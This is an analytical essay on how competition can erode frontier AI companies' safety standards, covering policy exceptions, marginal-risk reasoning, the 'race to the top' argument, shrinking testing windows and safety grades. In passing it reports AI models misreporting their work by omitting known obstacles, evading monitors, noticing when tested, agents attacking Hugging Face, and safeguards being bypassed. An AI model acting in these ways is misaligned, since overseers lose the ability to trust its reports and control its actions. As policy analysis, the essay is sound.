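Companies that match each other's safety standards can start a decline by misjudging those standards. When they know each other's standards, matching only spreads a decline that has already begun. Suppose two companies are both at 6, and each believes the other's standard is 0.5 lower than it is, which could easily happen when companies keep their safeguards secret. One drops to 5.5 to match. The other then believes its rival is at 5 and drops to 5, which leads the first to believe its rival is at 4.5. Both keep lowering their standards, though each intends only to match the other.

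### Ten releases that each add a little

Standards can also fall when companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose every company considers a 10 per cent increase acceptable, and ten releases, from any mix of companies, each add 10 per cent to the existing risk. Every company has kept to its limit, but the risk is 1.21 times its original level after two releases and 2.6 times after ten (1.1¹⁰).

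The result depends on what the 10 per cent refers to:

| Releases | 10% of the risk at the time of each release | 10% of the original risk for each release | 10% of the original risk for all releases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Fixing the baseline slows the increase, but only a limit on the total stops it. Somebody would have to divide the permitted total among competing companies.

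Judging a model only by the risk it adds to those already available can still be sound. A second model that helps attackers no more than the first adds little danger, and withholding it would mostly inconvenience honest users. But companies usually release a model because it improves on what people already have, and they estimate the added risk from rough tests. Ten companies could each honestly report a small added risk without any of them accounting for the combined increase.

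Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risk from its models even when their marginal risk is small. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and proceeds partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits justify going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers could then see from successive reports whether the total was rising, provided Anthropic estimated it well.

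### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with a weaker safety policy would not have met that description.

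The second version, adopted in October 2024, changed the exception, which appeared in a footnote, from a response to an attack into a response to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" measures. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government for regulation.

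Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause if safeguards could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so expecting a careless release by a rival was sufficient to prompt the change.

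Anthropic also changed its default for future safeguards from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not match it to a lower standard that it promises to raise only if rivals raise theirs or it has a clear lead. On the invented scale, two companies under the old rule would both start at 10 and stay there until one lowered its standard. Under the new rule, both could start at 6 and wait for the other to improve. Either rule works if everyone cooperates, but under the new one, one company has to improve first without being sure that others will follow.

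Appendix A of the policy contains the promises that depend on what rivals do. A "highly capable" model in that appendix means one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
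| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

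Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where safety standards would start to ratchet down. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company. In November 2026 it said that it had met the research threshold, which makes the two promises more relevant. The first would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that OpenAI and every other competitor were well behind. A single competitor without a strong safety argument would release it from the second.

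Anthropic attributed the rewrite not only to competition but also to ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said that this would undermine the policy's intent. A company would have to revise an unattainable standard even if it had no rivals.

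Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and stress that Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger future safeguards, not any safeguard already in place. For instance, protection against theft of its models by states became a recommendation for the whole industry. They worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own without adding comparable transparency. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning about collective action implies it should push harder for regulation, although they recognise that the politics are difficult.

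### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI adopted its own exception in April 2025, announcing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The full text in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a system. It then sets three conditions: the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

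These conditions would change the example of the three companies. A company with a standard of 10 could lower it only to just above 6, and the duty to confirm the rival's standard would help prevent two companies from driving each other down by mistake. But if the company with the lowest standard then dropped to 5, the others could follow it to just above 5. The condition about overall risk also has the weakness shown in the example of the ten releases, because increases in risk that aren't meaningful individually can add up to a meaningful one.

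Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't invoke this clause. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. This is sensible, since a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use another developer's model. But the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose each time the comparison affects a judgement, so outsiders could miss it if these comparisons gradually lowered the company's standards.

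The 2025 clause appears to remain in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. But OpenAI still used the April 2025 version to rate its Astra model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. The items on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement.

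### Baselines at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A company can limit a rival's influence on its safety standards by using a baseline fixed in the past. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve companies' policies, which differ in the baseline they use. The first column below describes each company's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, except for Meta and xAI, where it describes their general approach.

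| Developer | What it compares a model with | When it would halt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, as an example | Promises to delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | At the "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | Has conditions for halting both deployment and development |
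| Meta | Whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | Numerical benchmarks | Has conditions for halting deployment; METR lists none for development |

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, so a model's help to a would-be bomb-maker counts in full even if a rival's model already offers it. Rivals can therefore influence which safeguards OpenAI requires more easily than they can influence the point at which its thresholds apply. Google DeepMind's baseline gives its thresholds similar protection from rivals' influence.

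Meta's wording is more ambiguous. If "uniquely" compares frontier AI in general with other tools, a rival's release changes nothing. If it compares Meta's model with everything else on the market, a dangerous ability is no longer unique to the next model that has it once one company has released it. xAI's benchmark scores do not change when a competitor releases a model, but METR describes procedures that xAI "may utilize", which leaves the company plenty of discretion.

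### Whether anyone has used these clauses

No developer appears to have publicly invoked an exception of this kind. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still includes its statement that the situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has made none, but it could have relaxed its standards through ordinary judgements about safeguards without announcing it.

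OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 counts against the idea that no developer will tighten its safety standards unless its competitors do too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also required stronger isolation for risky work and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures came at great cost and delayed its research.

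OpenAI did this six months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, although it could have cited Anthropic's change as a reason to do less. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own, since its agents had just attacked Hugging Face and Astra showed signs of reaching the framework's highest level for hacking ability. The case shows that an accident and a worrying test result can outweigh competition for a while, but it gives little evidence of what a company would do without them.

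The evidence so far that competitors' releases push safety standards progressively lower consists mainly of policies that permit companies to relax their safeguards and incentives to do so. Companies have written clauses that would let them follow a careless rival, and Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected to need more freedom. To show that one company's release led another to lower its standards, an investigator would have to find a release with weaker safeguards, a later relaxation by another company, and records in which that company's staff cited the release as a reason.

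### Open-weight models as a floor

Open-weight models set the lowest baseline for marginal-risk arguments because users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Nobody can recall these models once people have copies, so a company can argue that restricting an ability in its own model protects almost nobody if open-weight models already have it.

Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, which is within the AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking ability. During those six months, safeguards on a new closed model deny attackers an ability they could not easily get elsewhere. Once open-weight models catch up, the same safeguards achieve much less. That may justify relaxing restrictions on an old model, but it is a poor reason to release a new one with weak safeguards, because a new model adds most to the risk when it first appears. The estimate covers only hacking,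 so a company would need separate evidence about biological weapons.

The leading companies may also help raise the baseline level of risk. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects advanced capabilities to "diffuse quickly" beyond the leading American labs as techniques spread and competitors adapt. If so, part of what open-weight models can do next year will come from what the leaders do now. Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of that risk might be avoidable if the leaders released less, or released more slowly.

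Rivals' weaker safeguards are also a better argument for relaxing protections against misuse than protections against accidents. A criminal who can get what they need from the least protected model doesn't need the others, but each developer's accident risk adds to the total. Suppose three careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident in a year, and a careless fourth has a 5 per cent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 8 per cent. If the three careful developers relax to the fourth's level, it rises to about 19 per cent. A rival's weaker safeguards are therefore a particularly bad reason to relax containment and monitoring during training.

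### Copying better practice

Companies also adopt each other's stronger safeguards. Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, eleven companies besides Anthropic had published one. Some companies have also built filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons requests.

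OpenAI acknowledges some of its borrowing. In its 2025 framework, it says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Its 2026 framework for legal compliance also draws on METR's original proposal for such policies.

Governments have made part of this improvement harder to reverse. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The developer still chooses much of the content. Frameworks have also spread faster than strong provisions within them, as the frameworks' low scores for risk governance showed.

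Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could also help them spread. It covers even expensive safeguards, as long as they would cost Anthropic no more than about what they cost the competitor. OpenAI's expanded monitoring would qualify if it were significantly better than what Anthropic already does and Anthropic could build it at a similar cost. If all three companies in the earlier example made and kept such a promise, and their costs were similar, those at 8 and 6 would work toward 10. But Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort, and a release can go ahead before that effort succeeds.

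A company's release is public immediately, but the company may keep a better safeguard secret for years for security or commercial reasons. Rivals can't copy a safeguard they don't know about, and they can see how quickly others are moving more easily than how carefully they work. If companies published what their safeguards cost and how many problems they catch, as OpenAI began to do with the cost of its monitoring, rivals could try to match those safeguards as well as the speed of releases.

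## The argument that racing makes AI safer

A careful developer might make the whole industry safer by competing in it, if its better practices can spread to other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this reasoning to explain why they build a technology they consider dangerous.

### The argument at its strongest

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not stop others from building it, and authoritarian states might build it first. He also argues that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so it matters who the developers are.

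A careful company in the lead can also do safety research that others can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares studying safety on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from how they misbehave.

A leading company can influence its rivals too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and hopes it will shape law as well as company policy.

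Another version of the argument depends on holding the lead. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises what the writer Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Careful companies would get as far ahead as they can and pause when AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They would use the time their lead gives them to make one system safe, then release it just before careless rivals catch up. Plan C is a fallback, because Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

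Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The distinction matters because plan C works only if a careful company leads, while a race to the top can reduce the risk even if a rival wins.

### From OpenAI's Charter to 2026

OpenAI used the argument in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. It argued that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

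The Charter also limited how far OpenAI would race. OpenAI feared that racing in the last stage of development would leave no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

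OpenAI's promise makes sense if the purpose of racing is to put a careful developer in front. Once another careful project is close to the goal, competing with it only adds haste. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival qualified, and a company that wants to win has a reason to decide that the rival doesn't.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, together with a cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. It also reported that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. OpenAI later removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise to step aside, though the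 company left the old Charter online. Altman now proposed sharing the technology broadly, so that nobody would hold what he called the "ring of power". Broad sharing addresses the danger of one group having too much power, but it does little to prevent accidents.

According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Like OpenAI before it, Anthropic has justified racing on safety grounds.

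Anthropic's position changed as well. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked there from 2024 to 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. In 2026 Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this remark among criticisms that Amodei replied to. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. By November he was writing that the race to the top also works from behind, though less powerfully, and that the whole industry should slow down.

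### When joining the race lowers the risk

An early forum post, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, put the argument as a condition. Anthropic's work might bring AGI forward by months or years, but it should bring forward a way of making AGI safe by more. A similar condition can be written in terms of risk. Joining the race lowers the risk only if:

*chance of changing who leads × difference in risk between the leaders > risk added by speeding everyone up*

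Suppose a careless leader would run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careful one 10 per cent. A careful company that joins the race has a 30 per cent chance of taking the careless leader's place, which lowers the overall risk by 3 percentage points (30 per cent of 10). But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds 4 points, the overall risk rises from 20 to 21 per cent.

The table varies these invented figures.

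| What the careful company does | Its own risk if it leads | Rivals' risk if they lead | Added by haste | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Joins, and everyone hurries | 10% | 20% | 4 points | 21% |
| Joins, with less haste | 10% | 20% | 2 points | 19% |
| Joins, with less haste, but its own standards slip | 15% | 20% | 2 points | 20.5% |
| Joins, everyone hurries, and rivals copy some safeguards | 10% | 18% | 4 points | 19.6% |
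| Stays behind the leaders, who copy fewer safeguards | – | 19% | 0.5 points | 19.5% |

Copying can make the argument hold even when there is a lot of haste, so Amodei's version is stronger than plan C. But comparing racing only with staying out isn't enough. As the last row shows, a company that follows closely might do slightly more good than one that leads, because it provokes less haste.

Overtaking an equally careful company does not make AI safer, so the 30 per cent is also smaller than the company's chance of winning, unless every rival it might displace is careless.

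Nobody has measured any of these quantities. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei, speaking when Anthropic listed its shares, on the "gigantic difference" between giving safety little attention and being obsessed with it. He may well be right, but the condition depends on how much Anthropic differs from whichever company would otherwise lead. If that is OpenAI, which has also paused training and expanded its monitoring, the difference is probably smaller.

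### Losing a counter-gradient

In Rasmussen's diagram, people who worry about safety supply much of the pressure away from the boundary. They ask for another week of tests when managers want an earlier release. Someone who accepts the racing argument has a safety reason to side with the managers, because the extra week could help a careless rival take the lead.

In the earlier example with a fixed boundary, a net pressure of 0.2 units a month used up the 10-unit margin in 50 months. Suppose cost and effort create 0.5 units of pressure a month, and employees' concern about safety offsets 0.3 of that. If the employees stop objecting, the net pressure rises to 0.5 and the margin lasts 20 months. If their concern leads them to push equally hard for speed, the net pressure rises to 0.8 and the margin lasts 12.5 months.

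The reversal is unlikely to be complete. A filter that blocks requests about biological weapons costs money and annoys some customers, but it doesn't have to delay the next model, so people who believe in racing can support it wholeheartedly. Precautions that take time, such as longer tests and pauses, are more likely to lose their support. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. This is one former employee's impression, but it concerns the kind of decision where the counter-gradient should weaken first.

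Drift then undermines the justification for racing. In the example with 2 points of haste, racing stops reducing the risk once the careful company's own risk passes about 13 per cent. Its rivals' risk is still 20 per cent, so its employees can truthfully say that they are much more careful than the competition, and they may not notice that the argument for racing no longer holds.

### Objections and replies

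The case for racing gets stronger as a company's opinion of its rivals gets worse. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a pessimistic view of competitors, especially OpenAI, and makes it harder for Anthropic to trust them enough to agree on a slower pace. Employees who have built their identities around doing good also find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful.

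*Contra Scott on SURA* objects that rivals can reason in the same way. Suppose the real risk is 15 per cent whichever company leads, but two companies each believe it would be 10 per cent if they led and 20 per cent if the other did. Each expects racing to reduce the risk by 3 points by making a safer leader more likely, and to add 2 points through haste, so both race. Neither would actually be a safer leader, so the reduction doesn't happen, and their combined haste raises the risk from 15 to 19 per cent. Companies with good intentions can still make this mistake, and they would need an outside comparison of their safeguards to discover it.

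Other critics doubt that a careful leader would be safe enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the forum writer CA23 expects Anthropic's usable lead to be less than a month when it matters. If both are right, plan C fails even if the leading company is completely sincere.

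Amodei's version can work without a long lead, but only if the practices that spread are good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. On this view, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the safety improvements that result will not be enough to control it.

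Some former industry insiders now see Anthropic as a danger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. The signatories include prominent scientists and safety researchers, but also founders of other AI companies, and they may not agree on why Anthropic's strategy is wrong. The number of signatories indicates how much trust Anthropic has lost, but not whether it has raised the risk.

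Defenders can point to Anthropic's influence on law. Amodei says the company played a key part in California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Sceptics see self-interest in such efforts. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the two companies appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both views could be true of the same law, since a rule can make the industry safer and also suit a company's business.

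The effect on rivals is harder to establish. Rivals' safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* points out that regulatory pressure on all the companies could explain this. CA23, though a critic, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices. Anthropic gave a mixed assessment in February 2026. It had hoped that a model reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this mostly did not happen.

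Safety research was a good reason to reach the frontier when researchers could learn little from weaker models, but it no longer requires building stronger models quickly. Amodei now describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reason to study existing models before building stronger ones. Some dangers may appear only in stronger models, so researchers will eventually need them.

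On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It will also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Its shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors want, but it does not support the fear that they would punish any delay.

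A six-week delay is longer than the entire lead that CA23 predicts for Anthropic. If that estimate is right, the company has risked second place for safety, which counts against the claim that its concern for safety now only pushes it to go faster. This doesn't show whether it would accept a six-month delay.

A company could also pause without giving up the race permanently. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the safety organisation Resolution, proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that one company stop its capabilities research and move the staff to safety and products. If others did not follow, it would resume. The trial period would limit how much ground a careless rival could gain. Irving acknowledges that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others were responding.

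### Measuring whether the justification still holds

A company that races for the sake of safety should be able to show that its safeguards are better than its rivals'. Outside testers could check this by making the same 1,000 attempts to get past each company's safeguards. Suppose 20 succeed against the careful company and 40 against its main rival, and a year later the figures are 30 and 32. The careful company would still be ahead, but by 2 instead of 20, and its own safeguards would be stopping fewer attempts than before.

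The gap has shrunk from 20 to 2 because the rival improved by 8 and the careful company declined by 10. The rival's improvement supports the race to the top, while the careful company's decline is what drift would produce. Testers therefore have to publish both companies' results, because the gap alone would not show the decline. If the rival had instead improved to 20 and the careful company had stayed at 20, the race to the top would have succeeded, but the careful company would have lost its main safety reason for staying ahead.

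Investigators could check rivals' internal schedules to estimate how much a release by the careful company hurried them into releasing their own models earlier or cutting tests. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators can examine Anthropic's side of the comparison, but they would need the same access at its competitors to measure the difference.

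A company could also announce in advance how small the gap must become, or how careful a rival must be, before the company stops trying to lead. OpenAI's 2018 promise was such a rule. It would have been more credible if someone other than OpenAI had decided when it applied.

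## Evidence for and against drift, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival, but by 2026 the company's principles no longer included that promise. Frontier developers have left enough dated records of such changes since 2022 for outsiders to look for drift. A change counts as drift only if a practice gives less protection than it once did and nothing the company learned in the meantime justified the reduction. Because drift builds up from small decisions, one openly announced reversal is weaker evidence of it than a series of minor concessions.

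### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing each revision of a safety policy with the events before it. They expect a company that is learning to revise its policy after new information about safety, and one that is normalising deviance to revise it after competitive events, such as a rival's release. They also expect drift to make procedures more permissive and exceptions for competition more entrenched, and learning to leave capability thresholds "qualified or strengthened".

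In July 2026 Anthropic qualified its threshold for automated AI research in a way that made it harder to reach, so the company could make more progress before its heavier duties applied. Treating any qualification as learning rather than drift is therefore too generous. A safer test is to ask what a revision newly allows the company to do.

Timing alone is also weak evidence that competition caused a policy revision, because releases are so frequent. Suppose rivals release something important every three weeks on average, at irregular intervals. A company that revised its policy on a random day would have a 76 per cent chance of finding such a release in the previous 30 days. If important safety findings came every two months on average, the chance of finding one in the same period would be 39 per cent. An investigator who looked only at dates would therefore attribute most revisions to competition,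 even if it had influenced none of them. The investigator also needs to consider the company's stated reason and the direction of the change.

Greater openness can also make a company look worse. If a developer has 20 incidents one year and discloses 2, then has 10 the next year and discloses 8, the public count quadruples even though the real number halves. Companies said very little about such incidents in 2022, so a longer list in 2026 does not by itself mean that their safety practices have got worse.

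### Time for safety tests

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it did so partly because it was concerned that racing would lower safety standards. OpenAI also recruited forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration of AI development, but it launched the model without the extra delay.

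OpenAI's testing was more hurried a year later. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, testers completed the catastrophic-risk evaluations of GPT-4o in a single week in spring 2024 to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said that the week was long enough to complete the tests, and that leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. The same person said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time for testing in future.

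In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing at OpenAI had shrunk from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing and the o3 model had days, and that sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Chivers (2025) relayed the same contrast in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*.

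Comparing the six months for GPT-4 with the days for o3 overstates the decline in testing time, because the six months included research and changes to the model, while the days for o3 were for evaluation. Testing time also depended on who did the testing. Outside experts probed versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch, although OpenAI's own catastrophic-risk tests took a week.

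The time that particular outside groups had to test each model is a more consistent measure. The figures below come mostly from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. It omits the many tests whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing before release |
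|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
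| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from 2024 to the summer of 2025, contrary to what the newspaper reports would suggest, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell to zero. Both series are short, and a company may give one tester more time while giving another less. But the European code of practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks, and only METR's time with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release, came close.

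Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had so little time with Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, connects the short testing windows to Anthropic's release schedule, which by then was a model every month or two. Twenty working days would take up about half to nearly all of that interval.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the exclusion in the last row of the table as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's earlier work had led Anthropic to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so leaving it out was a practical loss. But only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which may explain the exclusion better than any reluctance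 to be tested. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI might also exclude the institute. If it did, the exclusion had ended by November, when the institute contributed findings to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some testers were getting days for their work, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Testers in that position are unlikely to insist on more time.

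Even if the testing period stays the same length, it allows fewer attempts as models take on longer tasks. In a week, a tester who can run 10 copies of a model at once can make 1,680 attempts at a one-hour task, but only 70 at a task that takes a day. A danger that appears once in 200 attempts would very probably show up in 1,680 attempts but probably not in 70.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks release is a poor reference point because models can do harm before they are released. A company could add a week of testing before release and still have used the model internally for months.

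A shorter testing window can be reasonable when a model differs little from its predecessor or when staff have automated their tests. OpenAI's team rehearsed its GPT-4o evaluations for weeks beforehand, which saved time without necessarily reducing quality. However, people involved in OpenAI's 2025 tests described them as less thorough. The UK institute could not finish its work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, having found a way past all the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

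### Safety reports at release

OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks on the day it launched the model. Two years later, several companies fell short of that practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety document, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

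These lapses look like early normalization of deviance. Each had an excuse, such as that the release was experimental or the model was below the frontier, and no visible harm followed. If the habit had spread, late reports would have become the norm.

Developers have instead published more since then. Anthropic's policy has required regular risk reports since February 2026. The part on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, alone runs to more than 60 pages and covers the company's internal monitoring and its limitations. Earlier safety documents described one model at a time, usually one about to go on sale. The August report also covers unreleased models, about which outsiders had known least.

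OpenAI has also published results that reflect badly on it. In its documentation for GPT-6.2, it disclosed that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the documentation in detail. These results are better evidence that the models had become harder to control, and that OpenAI had reported it, than that OpenAI's safety work had declined.

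Longer documents are not always better checked, so the extra pages may add little. Mowshowitz found that most of what Anthropic published about Opus 4.6 was Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. Some of the improvement may also come from legal duty, because California law has required safety disclosures at release since January 2026.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers from A to F. It published three sets of grades between December 2024 and December 2025.

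| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
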